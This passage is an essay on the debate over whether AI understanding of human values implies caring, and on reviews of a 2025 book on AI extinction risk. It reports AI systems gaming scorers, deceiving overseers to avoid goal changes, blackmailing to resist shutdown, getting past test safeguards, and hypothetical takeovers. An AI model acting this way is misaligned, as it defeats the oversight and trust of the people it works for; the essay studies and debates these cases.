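for the outcomes that matter. Making an AI care means building one that chooses its actions $a$ to bring about outcomes that this function rates highly:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb E\big[\hat V(x)\mid a\big].$$

An AI could understand human values perfectly without giving anybody a usable $\hat V$, since it might lie or say nothing. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 does answer when someone asks it whether an outcome is good or bad, and that it gives roughly the judgment an ordinary person would, in words anyone can read. It also tends to do what its user meant, even when the literal instruction was different. Barnett expected developers would soon be able to use a later model's answers as an adequate "human value function", and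 he offered to bet on it.

He claimed that MIRI's writers used to call both steps hard and now talked as though only the second had ever been hard. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anybody knew how to build the maximizer safely.

### The burning building and the flooded workshop

The oldest of the disputed texts is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, from November 2007. In it, he imagines someone in a wheelchair whose mother is inside a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that repeatedly resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. The pump has no mind and takes no instructions in English, so its owner holds up a photograph of the mother and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window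 and breaks her neck.

Adding more conditions to the wish doesn't help, because the owner also cares about the mother's health, her state of mind, and the family dog that might die fetching a fireman. Yudkowsky concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

Soares used a similar story in a talk in 2017. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop. Suppose the broom is a program whose goal is worth 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Its expected score is then the probability that the cauldron is full. A flood doesn't lower that score. Even if the program is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full, it still has reason to fetch another bucket that raises this to 99.99 percent. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" by the standards of fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that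 Mickey's goal left out other things he cared about. He saw the critical work as designing a process for learning values and connecting the AI's decisions properly to the result, which are almost exactly Barnett's two steps.

Barnett also quoted an article from Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment, and took Yudkowsky to be its author. The article describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. According to the article, having such a function "probably solves the whole problem" of identifying value for a superintelligence. GPT-4 judges short descriptions in which a person has already picked out what matters, so it is not that function. But the article treats finding the function as a central difficulty that remained unsolved in 2017.

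The best evidence for Barnett's reading comes from Soares, one of the three MIRI writers, who accepted much of Barnett's case more than a year before Barnett's post. In his 2022 exchange with Christiano, Soares agreed that GPT-3 already understood enough to solve the problem of the burning building. He said that he read the story, "perhaps ahistorically", as being about how hard it is to specify precisely what you want. He also expected AIs to form a fairly accurate idea of people's wishes without much difficulty. But he doubted that anyone could safely pick out that concept and have an AI optimize for it, because it would probably be closer to what people think they want than to what they would want if they were wiser.

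### What the same texts say about caring

Bensinger went through the quotations, and the context often supported MIRI. Barnett had cited Soares's statement, in a 2016 paper on value learning, that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger explained that Soares was imagining engineers who open up an AI, find the part that represents what humans want, and connect it to the AI's goals. This is difficult because the AI's model of the world keeps changing. Suppose engineers want an AI to make diamonds and define diamond by pointing to the carbon atoms in its model of physics. If the AI later discovers protons and neutrons and rebuilds its model around them, the old definition may no longer refer to anything. Getting an AI to answer moral questions well doesn't solve this problem.

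Soares also wrote in the abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He compared it to people who understand that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction but use contraception anyway. MIRI made the same comparison in its 2017 research agenda, and added that developers would have to deliberately build an AI to pursue the intended goals. MIRI suggested that the AI might learn those goals from examples, as programs learn to recognize cats in photographs even though nobody could define a cat by hand. MIRI therefore wasn't assuming that somebody would have to write out human morality line by line.

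Yudkowsky's 2016 talk is the strongest evidence on MIRI's side. He told a story about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, it makes people smile by making them happy. When it gets smarter, it proposes injecting them with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. When it gets smarter still, it plans to alter human brains to make their own opiates. It can now predict that the programmers would change its goal if they knew, so it behaves reassuringly. The programmers are delighted because it "seems to be getting lots of new moral problems right".

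That was seven years before GPT-4. Anyone who took the story seriously in 2016 would already have believed that correct moral answers from a powerful AI prove little about its goals. Barnett can fairly reply that the trouble in the story begins with a badly specified goal, and that Yudkowsky told it to explain why alignment is hard. The story includes both the difficulty of specifying a goal and the difficulty of inferring an AI's goals from its answers.

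The phrase MIRI's defenders most often quote, "the genie knows, but doesn't care", is the title of an essay Bensinger published in September 2013. Barnett noticed that the genie in the essay cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote, but not about what they meant by it. Bensinger agreed with most of this. He said he had written the essay before he worked at MIRI, and that parts of it now looked false or confusing, including the suggestion that programmers could give an advanced AI a goal they had written themselves.

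### Thirteen thousand bits

Yudkowsky told Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He considered prediction easy and deeply different from the hard problem of shaping what an AI prefers. He wrote that progress on prediction helps only in the way that smoother ball bearings would help somebody build a perpetual motion machine.

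In May 2024 Yudkowsky put a note at the top of the 2007 post, complaining that people misrepresented it. He wrote that its example was not literally about AI, and that it would have used an AI if it had been about what AIs can't do. A commenter objected that the post begins by sorting genies into three kinds, some of them intelligent, and that a day after publishing it Yudkowsky linked to it while mocking people who make wishes "to the genie of an imagined AI". Yudkowsky plainly meant the story to teach something about AI, but he is right that it isn't about what AIs can't do. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so its failure can't be evidence that he expected a superintelligence to misunderstand.

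In a longer comment that year, Yudkowsky explained what he had wanted the story to establish. Human values contain a certain amount of information, perhaps "13,333 bits or whatever", and all of it has to get into an AI's preferences. He thought that any figure between a hundred bits and a billion would leave approximately the same problem. If a goal were a random string of 13,333 bits, the chance of hitting the right one would be

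$$2^{-13{,}333}\approx10^{-4{,}014}.$$

If human values were ten times simpler, the chance of hitting them by luck would be about $10^{-401}$, and even if they took only a hundred bits to specify, it would be about $10^{-30}$. So evidence that values are simpler than people feared does not make a lucky hit more likely in practice.

Nobody plans to pick an AI's goal at random, though. Yudkowsky himself allowed that the post did not rule out an easy way to supply the information, such as having people enter 13,333 yes-or-no answers. A person who picks the better of two chatbot replies supplies at most one bit, and companies collect far more than 13,333 such choices. If his figure is anywhere near right, the amount of information is no longer the obstacle. The remaining question is whether the information ends up in the AI's preferences or only in its picture of the people rating it.

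Another commenter gave a summary of the dispute that Barnett accepted. MIRI had said that human values are a small target, which nobody would hit by luck. Barnett was saying that language models make the directions to the target very short, because a program can now call GPT and ask it what is good.

Short directions are not enough if directions to bad goals are just as short. Let $W$ be everything the AI knows about the world, and let $K(g\mid W)$ be the number of bits needed to point to goal $g$ for an AI that knows $W$. If training favours simple goals, each extra bit halving the odds, then

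$$\frac{P(\text{good goal})}{P(\text{bad goal})}=2^{K(\text{bad}\mid W)-K(\text{good}\mid W)}.$$

One commenter argued that better knowledge makes every goal easier to point to, including dangerous ones. Suppose the good goal takes 40 bits to specify and a bad one takes 30. The odds are then about 1,000 to 1 against the good goal, and they stay the same if the AI learns more and the figures fall to 20 and 10. This is a real gap in Barnett's case for optimism. But the argument does not show that the two figures fall by the same amount, and human goals might well be easier to represent than alien ones for a model that learned from human writing.

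### Phoning a friend

Bensinger replied more bluntly to the short program. He wrote that an instruction to "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also short, and nobody thinks the telephone solved part of the alignment problem. An AI could always have consulted a human, who understands human values at least as well as GPT-4 does. He asked what specific problem asking a machine solves.

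One answer is that using a model costs less than paying people. If a developer wants to grade ten million attempts during training and a person needs a minute for each, the grading would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. A model can do it quickly, and developers already use models to grade other models. Barnett stressed this advantage when he later returned to the argument. He wrote that the important discovery was that people now have a cheap, explicit representation of human values to use in training, not that those values are simple.

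Other commenters pointed out that the person on the phone lacks context. A powerful AI might have a plan too long to explain, and the person would be too slow to follow it. A language model inside the AI could share the AI's knowledge and judge every step. One commenter compared this to consulting somebody as smart as yourself whose brain is plugged directly into yours. The comparison describes the hope fairly, but it assumes that the language model can keep up with the AI's planning and stay honest.

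The phone analogy works better as an objection to relying on the judge's answers under pressure. Suppose a judge with ordinary human sense wrongly approves one terrible plan in every million plans it sees. An AI that considers ten plans will almost never come across such a mistake. An AI that searches ten million plans for the one with the highest rating will find at least one with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^7}\approx99.995\%,$$

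and it may well choose it, since a plan that fools the judge can score higher than any honest one. In the 2007 story, too, everyone would have rejected the exploding gas main if somebody had described it to them first. The danger lay in how hard the pump searched.

Barnett accepted some of this. He wrote that a human-level specification might go wrong if an AI optimized it to the extreme, and that people would still have to learn how to supervise systems smarter than themselves. He hoped that millions of well-behaved AIs of about human ability would help with that.

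Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, asked whether such an AI would learn to want good outcomes or high ratings from the judge. He imagined it reading a paper that contains a harmful text known to fool the judge. An AI that wanted good outcomes would ignore the text, and one that wanted high ratings would use it, but the two might behave identically until they read the paper. Even an AI with a goal between these, such as doing whatever the judge would approve of if it were working normally, could use the text, because it fools the judge without anyone tampering with the judge. Barnett thought his general strategy was more likely than not to work to his own satisfaction, but it depends on solving this problem.

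### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter who had read the whole thread thought that the two sides meant different things by "human values". On this reading, Barnett and most of the others meant what people say when asked what they value or would do. MIRI meant what people would value after learning more and reflecting properly, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can report the values people have now, but working out what they would value on reflection might take moral discoveries as difficult as new science. The commenter thought that GPT-4 was nowhere near making them.

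Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that no training data could fully mark out the boundaries of a category like "good", because the future will contain cases nobody has imagined. Soares now made a related distinction. He wrote that the hard part had always been "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", rather than working out that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He denied that ordinary people could single out such concepts directly either, but thought careful people could do it indirectly, by telling an AI to find out what they would want on reflection.

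Barnett had asked Soares for something that models would not be able to do. Soares proposed training a model only on pre-1990 text and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with an indirect answer of this kind on their own. The prediction is clear but expensive to test, and Soares considered it only loosely related to the ability he had in mind.

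The distinction explains some of the confusion, but it doesn't justify the old examples. People don't need moral philosophy to know that a rescuer shouldn't blow up the building, or that filling a cauldron isn't worth flooding the workshop. Barnett also pointed out that Yudkowsky had not required the first powerful AI to have perfect values. On Arbital around 2015, Yudkowsky had recommended building one for a limited task, which he thought might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In 2022 he wrote that he would settle for an AI that didn't kill everyone.

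Bensinger agreed that the target could be modest. He said he would be satisfied with an AI that built the equipment for scanning and emulating human brains and then shut itself down, a task that would need no new moral ideas. For such an AI, the ordinary meaning of "human values" is nearly enough. Barnett is right that language models have made that meaning much easier to convey, but the hard part is making sure that the AI stops when it should.

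### What arrived before superintelligence

Yudkowsky kept defending what he had said about superintelligences, which several critics thought missed the point. A commenter called gallabytes wrote that Yudkowsky used to expect AIs to grasp human concepts only after they became superintelligent, or very slightly before. According to gallabytes, everyone agreed that Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to understand people, and the dispute was about the period before superintelligence, which had turned out much more gradual than he expected.

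There is some evidence for that expectation. Somebody once wrote to Yudkowsky that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and he replied that he would try to remember the line. Bensinger granted that this could be called a failed prediction, but he did not see how it showed that Yudkowsky considered language a major part of the alignment problem. Another commenter thought the prediction had not failed and still had time to come true, because the original remark had compared the gap between the two tasks to the few decades between the first chess programs and the ones that beat grandmasters.

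A commenter in the 2024 discussion explained why the order of events matters. There used to be a paradox, because an AI has to understand human values before it can care about them, but an AI capable enough to understand them would already be deadly if it didn't care. Language models resolved this by understanding a great deal while they were still weak, so developers can use that understanding in training before an AI is dangerous. Barnett suspected that MIRI had overlooked this option because its writers expected AI to master language too late for that to help.

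Yudkowsky gave a partial answer. He called the arrival of AI through deep learning a "huge update against alignment success", because the networks are so opaque. He considered language models a small update in favour, because readable sentences might become an essential part of how an AI thinks. That possibility had also drawn MIRI to its Visible Thoughts Project. He wanted an AI with unusual values, such as having little impact on the world and accepting correction, and did not want to put a model's idea of ordinary morality in charge of anything. He argued that humans don't have these unusual values, so a model can't learn them from human text. A commenter replied that people often write about deference and caution. A model can clearly learn what such words mean, but Yudkowsky doubts whether it can learn to hold those values.

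### Which claims changed

In 2013, 2016 and 2017, MIRI's writers distinguished, with examples, between an AI understanding human values and caring about them. The AI in the story about smiles illustrates this distinction. They therefore did not invent it after GPT-4, and Barnett never said they did.

MIRI's thinkers also presented specification as hard in its own right. It is the subject of the burning-building story, the first difficulty in Soares's talk, and half of what he called the critical work. Barnett is therefore right to reject the idea that only making an AI care about human values was supposed to be hard. Bensinger made a more careful claim, that the main problem had always been aiming a superintelligence at any goal at all, and that choosing the right goal was a "smaller but nontrivial additional step". He recalled that in 2014 MIRI had reluctantly settled on "value specification"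 as its term for whatever remains once engineers can make an AI reliably produce diamonds. He suspected that its use of the term had been "needlessly confusing".

The main change was in emphasis. Soares said he had usually begun with the fragility of human values because that was the easiest first step for most audiences, and had moved on to harder points later. Bensinger thought in retrospect that MIRI should have been more explicit about the difficulty of giving an AI the goal its developers chose. So the public explanation gave specification more weight than MIRI's leaders say they gave it in private. Their account may well be true, but readers could only judge what MIRI published. When a good part of the problem MIRI described in public gets easier, readers can reasonably expect its overall estimate of the difficulty to fall at least a little.

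MIRI's writers also changed their minds outright about a few things. Bensinger acknowledged that they had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, and he no longer thought that programmers would write an AI's goal by hand. He had also come to doubt the cauldron example, though he insisted that it had always been a puzzle for theorists, who could not write even a simple formula for an AI that fills a cauldron and then stops. Soares had included qualifications about systems smart enough to foresee being switched off, but a critic remembered MIRI saying "over and over again" that nobody knew how to make a general-purpose AI do simple everyday tasks without wanting to take over the world. Bensinger now prefers Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, in which an AI must make two strawberries identical down to their cells without causing a catastrophe.

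The theory is harder to test with the strawberry example than with the cauldron, because no AI can yet attempt the strawberry task. In a 2024 reply to Yudkowsky, Barnett asked how capable an AI would have to be before the predicted problems appeared, and suggested two future observations that might count against the theory. The first would be a model that matches the top one percent of people at long computer tasks, follows instructions as intended, and lets its owners shut it off or modify it. The second would be shops selling the duplicated strawberries with everyone still alive. Reviewers of MIRI's 2025 book later made the same complaint, that no observation short of disaster seemed to count against the theory.

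The agents of late 2026 are partway to the first of these. They can finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. Barnett's test requires agents that can pursue a goal for months or do most remote jobs unaided, and they can't yet do either. Developers routinely switch off old models and retrain new ones. So far the result favours Barnett, but only slightly, because MIRI's writers also expected weaker systems to accept correction.

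### Whether models act on what they know

Bensinger had given a reason to expect AIs to understand people long before they care about them. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs, he wrote, but not against wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about people will probably reason badly about chemistry too, and training will correct it, but an AI that doesn't care about people can be as good at chemistry as one that does. Suppose developers want an AI to maximize diamonds, but it wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds is the best way to be left alone to do that, it will make diamonds throughout training and receive the same reward as an AI that wanted to make them.

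The writer 1a3orn answered that developers decide which behaviour training penalizes. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes a model for behaving badly just as it does for a mistake in chemistry. Later examples can be more detailed, so a model that learns never to lie can also learn the exceptions. This works for every kind of bad behaviour that the developers can recognize, but not for a model that behaves well only because somebody is grading it, which is the case that worried Bensinger.

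Alex Turner questioned whether anybody knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not share them, and asked what evidence about its inner workings could support that claim. His challenge is fair, and it applies to optimists too. Vojta Kovarik, who agreed with much of MIRI's position, thought that current models already cared about people's preferences in some sense. His concern was whether a much more powerful AI would still care about those preferences, and care about nothing else that conflicted with them.

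Evidence from 2025 shows that a model can correctly identify what people want and still do something else. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the program that scored its work. When METR asked o3 ten times whether it had done what the user intended in one such case, it answered no every time. A commenter in the argument with Yudkowsky had described a harmless version of this, in which a chatbot asked for a poem without rhymes often writes one that rhymes, though it may be able to recognize rhyme.

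The same month, Anthropic's researchers tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated office. In one test, the model read in the company's email that an executive was about to shut it down, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of the runs. Models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, and did it anyway. Direct instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it. The researchers had left the models few other options, and knew of no similar case in real use. A model might also have been continuing the story the setting suggested, as Janus's picture of a simulator would predict, but even then its knowledge that blackmail is wrong did not prevent it.

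These results fit MIRI's distinction between understanding and caring, but they don't support its pessimism about how hard it is to produce caring. Most of the time, models use what they know about people's intentions. The rewrite of Bun could not have succeeded with an agent that kept finding perverse readings of its instructions, though it helped that the engineer could run tests and correct it.

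Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious in general, a result relevant to both sides of the argument. The model's good conduct was easy to undo. But the change could spread so widely only if the model connected many kinds of bad behaviour. If it connects the good kinds in the same way, developers may be able to encourage all of them without listing each one, which the owner of the Outcome Pump had to do. Barnett's short set of directions would then work on a model's behaviour as well as on its answers.

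Kovarik had said he would be more optimistic if there were a language model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Developers still use such filters on their strongest models.

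## The 2025 book on language models, and what reviewers concluded

Barnett and his opponents argued mostly before people who had followed MIRI for years. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a short book for everybody else, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with methods like today's, it will kill everyone, and they want governments to agree to prevent it. They write in *Resources for Introduction* that the book covers the whole core argument and that its long online supplement answers common questions.

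By 2025 the most capable AIs were language models, which Yudkowsky had not expected to advance so far. Reviewers who knew MIRI's earlier writing therefore wanted to know whether MIRI's argument had changed with the technology.

### Grown, not crafted

The book's second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". Engineers write the training program, but gradient descent sets the parameters, and nobody can look at billions of numbers and work out why the model behaves as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Resources for Chapter 2* that modern AIs therefore break many of the assumptions people make about human inventions.

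One example in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which began calling itself MechaHitler on July 8, 2025. The paper calls this bad in different ways depending on whether Grok's builders did it on purpose or were pushing Grok in some other direction and couldn't predict the effect. It also cites the researchers who introduced SwiGLU, a network component found by a kind of blind testing. They had no explanation for its success and credited it to "divine benevolence".

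Yudkowsky recalls a conference on AI policy in Washington where two people asked him how a transformer works. He was some way into his answer when they told him that they were AI programmers, going round to see whether anyone there knew. He was the first who did. Even so, he doubts that most policymakers need the details. He thinks a few consequences matter more, such as the cost of making a model consider longer texts. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so ten times as many tokens means

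$$\frac{(10n)^2}{n^2}=100$$

times as many comparisons.

In 2008, Yudkowsky called powerful but opaque techniques a nightmare scenario. He and Soares now describe them as the industry's normal practice.

### What a text predictor has to know

Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why a machine that predicts words might understand anything. In *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, they describe a hospital report in which a patient becomes confused and starts to shake. The text breaks off just before the result of a blood test for ammonia. The doctor who wrote the report only had to copy the result, but a model has to guess it. In their example, the model assigns a probability of 70 percent to "elevated" and 20 percent to "normal", and the next word is "normal".

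Inside the network, each possible word $i$ has a score $z_i$, which the model converts into a probability $q_i$. If $y_i$ is 1 for the word that really came next and 0 for all the others, and the penalty $L$ uses natural logarithms, then

$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=q_i-y_i.$$

Training therefore pushes the score for "normal" up with a strength of 0.8 and the score for "elevated" down with a strength of 0.7. Every parameter that contributed to those scores changes slightly. The model learns very little from one patient, and "elevated" may have been the sensible guess. Over many reports, though, a model that has learned some medicine will receive lower penalties than one that has only learned how doctors write.

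*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives another example, the transcript of a student questioning a physics professor, who thinks in silence and then answers. To predict the answer, a model has to predict what the professor was thinking. The piece concludes that an AI that can predict a physicist's answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the physicist.

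This is the main idea of Yudkowsky's 2023 essay, and it has the same gap, because it doesn't show that training will ever produce such a good predictor. The supplement is more careful than the essay. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a model with too few parameters might only learn to write medical-sounding gibberish. They say they don't know whether language models can automate science. They claim only that training on human text is no fundamental barrier, which was a safe claim in 2025.

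### From predicting to steering

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that reinforcement learning turns a model from a pure predictor, which tries to match its training text, into something that also steers. A model steers when it chooses its output to bring something about, which it learns to do when developers reward it for succeeding at tasks. In their example, ChatGPT is telling a dirty joke and may be able to predict that it ends in a swear word, but it often steers to a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing.

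Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that pure prediction would eventually lead to steering too, since a good predictor has to direct its attention to the important parts of a problem. That is a guess, and directing attention is very different from having plans for the world. But they are right that the question hardly matters now, because developers train all the leading models to complete tasks.

Their main story about a real model concerns OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length. Before releasing it in September 2024, OpenAI tested it on hacking exercises in which it had to break into a server and retrieve a secret string. In one exercise, a bug kept the server from starting, which should have made the task impossible. But o1 scanned the network and found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake. It tried to find out why the server had failed, then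 launched a new copy of the server with an instruction to print the secret.

The blogger cipher's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2* places the story about o1 on page 51 and notes that the testers had prompted the model to hack. They wanted o1 to get the string, and it did so by a route they had not foreseen. This is good evidence that training for success also trains persistence, and that persistence carries over to situations outside the training. But because o1 was doing what its testers had asked, the story doesn't show that it wanted anything they didn't.

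### Mink

Yudkowsky and Soares return to MIRI's old comparison with evolution to argue that an AI will want other things. Soares's example in 2016 was contraception, and ice cream and monasteries make the same point. Nobody who knew only that evolution selects for reproduction could have predicted any of them, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals of a trained AI to be just as hard to predict.

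They illustrate this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users chatting. Scott Alexander retells its possible futures on Astral Codex Ten. In the simplest one, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them express delight at its conversation. If it turns out to prefer artificial partners, it kills everyone and talks to those instead. It might also find that strings like "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp" affect it as opioids affect people, exciting it more than any conversation, and spend eternity receiving them. Throughout training, Mink would say it wanted good chats with humans.

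The best criticism of the comparison with evolution is in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. This is the same Matthew Barnett who argued with MIRI about human values. The three founded Mechanize, a company working to automate labour, and they begin by acknowledging that their critics say its work will destroy the world. They point out that evolution can change only the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in a network. The human genome holds roughly $6\times10^9$ bits, and a brain has something like $10^{14}$ connections. Even at one bit per connection, that is

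$$\frac{10^{14}}{6\times10^{9}}\approx17{,}000$$

times as much as the genome can hold. Evolution therefore had no way to specify most of what a person comes to think and want. Barnett and colleagues consider gradient descent much more like learning within a lifetime. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so "You do get what you train for."

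The LessWrong user S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replied that plenty of people grow up where everyone condemns sex outside marriage and have it anyway. That is a fair reply, because a person can sincerely hold a rule and still break it, as some of the blackmailing models did after calling blackmail unethical. Still, Barnett and colleagues have the stronger argument. Gradient descent gives developers detailed control, which is a good reason to expect a closer match between training and result than evolution achieved, though it doesn't guarantee one. The researchers who trained GPT-4o to write insecure code also had fine control over its parameters, yet the model gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

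### Easy calls and hard calls

The book warns about superintelligence of any kind, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which technology will produce it. In the supplement, their answer to the question "Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?" begins "It isn't clear". They say they discuss language models because that approach is working now and because it shows how little anyone knows about the minds companies are building.

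This rests on a distinction they draw in the introduction. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, singles out the passage as one of the strongest in the book. Some things about the future are hard calls and others are easy ones, and their first example of an easy call is a lottery ticket. Nobody can say which numbers will come up, but in a lottery where players choose 6 numbers out of 49, there are

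$$\binom{49}{6}=13{,}983{,}816$$

possible draws, so anyone can safely predict that a particular ticket won't win the jackpot. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts their conclusion, the easy call about superhuman AI is that by default people lose control of it.

People sometimes foresee an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly because birds could, although early designs for flapping wings came to nothing. Humans likewise show that intelligence is physically possible, which was always a good reason to expect smarter machines eventually. But da Vinci's reasoning doesn't show whether flying would be safe, and "everyone dies" is a claim about safety.

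It is easy to predict that a lottery ticket will lose because the possible draws can be counted and are known to be equally likely. Nobody can do the same for the goals an AI might end up with. Training doesn't pick among possible goals at random, so a defender of MIRI has to show more than that most of them are bad for people.

The conditions under which the defence works are easy to write down. Let $D$ be disaster, and let the different routes to superintelligence be $r_1, r_2$ and so on. Then

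$$P(D)=\sum_i P(r_i)\,P(D\mid r_i).$$

Suppose somebody in 2008 gave text-trained networks a 10 percent chance of being the route and thought every route had a 95 percent chance of leading to disaster. Their total probability of disaster would be 95 percent, and it would stay there when text-trained networks turned out to be the route. If they had instead given text-trained networks only a 50 percent chance of leading to disaster, the total would have been $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.5$, or 90.5 percent, and would have fallen to 50 percent once those networks turned out to be the route. Misjudging which route comes first is therefore harmless only if the routes are about equally dangerous. Somebody who considers a route unlikely also has little reason to study how dangerous it would be.

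In at least one good example, MIRI predicted the right outcome but not how it would happen. Alexander recalls that around 2005 people told Yudkowsky nobody would be stupid enough to give a dangerous AI access to the internet, and that MIRI's side answered with ingenious ways it might hack its way out. Companies then connected their AIs to the internet without any persuasion. Yudkowsky was right that isolation wouldn't last, but he overestimated how much the AI would have to do to end it. He and Soares still spend part of the book on the hacks, though Alexander thinks "lol" is a good enough answer by now.

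David Shariatmadari, who reviewed the book for the Guardian, raised a less flattering case. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. He was badly wrong about the date. The defence allows for this mistake, since dates are hard calls, and he soon gave up many of the views he held then. Nobody can check the rest of the forecast, because the nanotechnology he had in mind still hasn't arrived. But the episode shows that he could make a hard call confidently without recognizing that it was hard, so readers have some reason to ask for more than his word about which calls are easy.

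### Whether the argument kept up with the technology

Clara Collier's review for Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible* (2025), made the most detailed case that the book is out of date. She takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, and she credits Yudkowsky with admitting that he was wrong about neural networks. But she objects that almost everything he imagined in 2008 about how AI would work turned out differently, yet he and Soares reached exactly the same conclusions, and she found their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence".

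Collier's main example is the chapter about growing AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't put ethics into a grown AI by hand, so it will have alien values. But in 2006, when Yudkowsky thought people would craft AIs, he also expected them to have alien values. Collier asks why it matters that AIs are grown if superintelligence is dangerous however people make it. She thinks growing an AI might even help, since the most capable models learn from human writing.

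Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered Collier the same month in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He agrees that the danger doesn't depend on the architecture. He thinks the book discusses language models partly because readers know about them, and partly to show which tools developers have for aligning them and which they lack. Collier had described the old argument as a fear that an AI's values would change while it improved itself. Harms instead recalls the problem being that nobody knew how to write down the right values in the first place, or how to write a process that would find them.

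Yudkowsky's 2008 texts support Harms on this and weaken Collier's example, because Yudkowsky already considered opaque techniques more dangerous than careful design. When he says that growing AIs makes things worse, he is repeating a view he stated before it happened. Collier has a stronger point about human writing, a feature of the new technology that Yudkowsky hadn't allowed for and that might make things better.

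Harms also reports a change in Yudkowsky's thinking, which Yudkowsky described to him or a colleague around the time of the review. The old posts on the fragility of value had warned about near misses, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not music or freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares say little about such cases in the book because Yudkowsky now thinks the technology is too crude to come that close. He expects an AI's goals to look roughly right in training but turn out very different when it can pursue them fully.

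So he has updated, contrary to what Collier suggests, and become more pessimistic. That pessimism may be justified. But by the rule Turner applied to hashed predictions, if he counts the success of crude methods as bad news, he should have been prepared to count some other result as good news. The obvious candidate is language models' ability to understand people, to which he has given little weight.

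The philosopher Will MacAskill made a complaint similar to Collier's in a short review, which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among its critiques. He had hoped the book would update MIRI's view to account for recent machine learning and for criticism of its older arguments, and he didn't think it had. Bensinger opened his reply on the EA Forum by saying that MacAskill seemed to accept that companies were racing to build something that threatened the whole world, yet more or less wanted governments to let them. That is a reasonable challenge to MacAskill's politics, but it doesn't answer his complaint that the book hadn't updated MIRI's view.

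### Sable's sixteen hours

Collier had first written that everything in the book depended on an intelligence explosion, or FOOM. Harms disagreed, and pointed to the story that fills the middle of the book. In it, an AI called Sable takes over the world without improving itself very much, and becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that the danger doesn't require an explosion. They also say there might be thousands of superhuman AIs, not just one.

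Collier conceded that her wording had been inaccurate. In the revised review she says the book depends on a "fast takeoff", a sharp rise from below human ability to far above it, and she reports that Yudkowsky denies this too. In the comments under Harms's essay, she stood by a weaker claim, that the story works only if the first dangerous AI is radically different from the ones before it.

In the story, engineers let Sable think for sixteen hours overnight on all their chips, using a new method called parallel scaling, which makes it smarter the more chips it has. During the night it works out how to get past its safeguards. Collier took this as an AI waking up with new abilities and desires. A LessWrong commenter replied that she had got the details wrong. The commenter said that earlier versions of Sable had had similar thoughts but weren't capable enough to act on them, and that human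 engineers had invented the advances that made Sable capable enough. The commenter added that large training runs often combine several advances, and that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 could be described similarly.

The commenter is right about what happens in the story, but Alexander, who recommends the book, had the same reaction as Collier. He wrote that parallel scaling seemed like a technology invented to justify every way the authors' expectations differ from those of more moderate people. He said that if the authors think it is likely, they should have argued for it, because the disagreement is really about that.

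One sudden advance would be no great flaw in a story about what might happen, but Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to prove more than that. She would have agreed with a book that argued for an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. To justify their title, they need to show that the story ends the same way when progress is gradual, and Sable's overnight advance is sudden.

### Only one try

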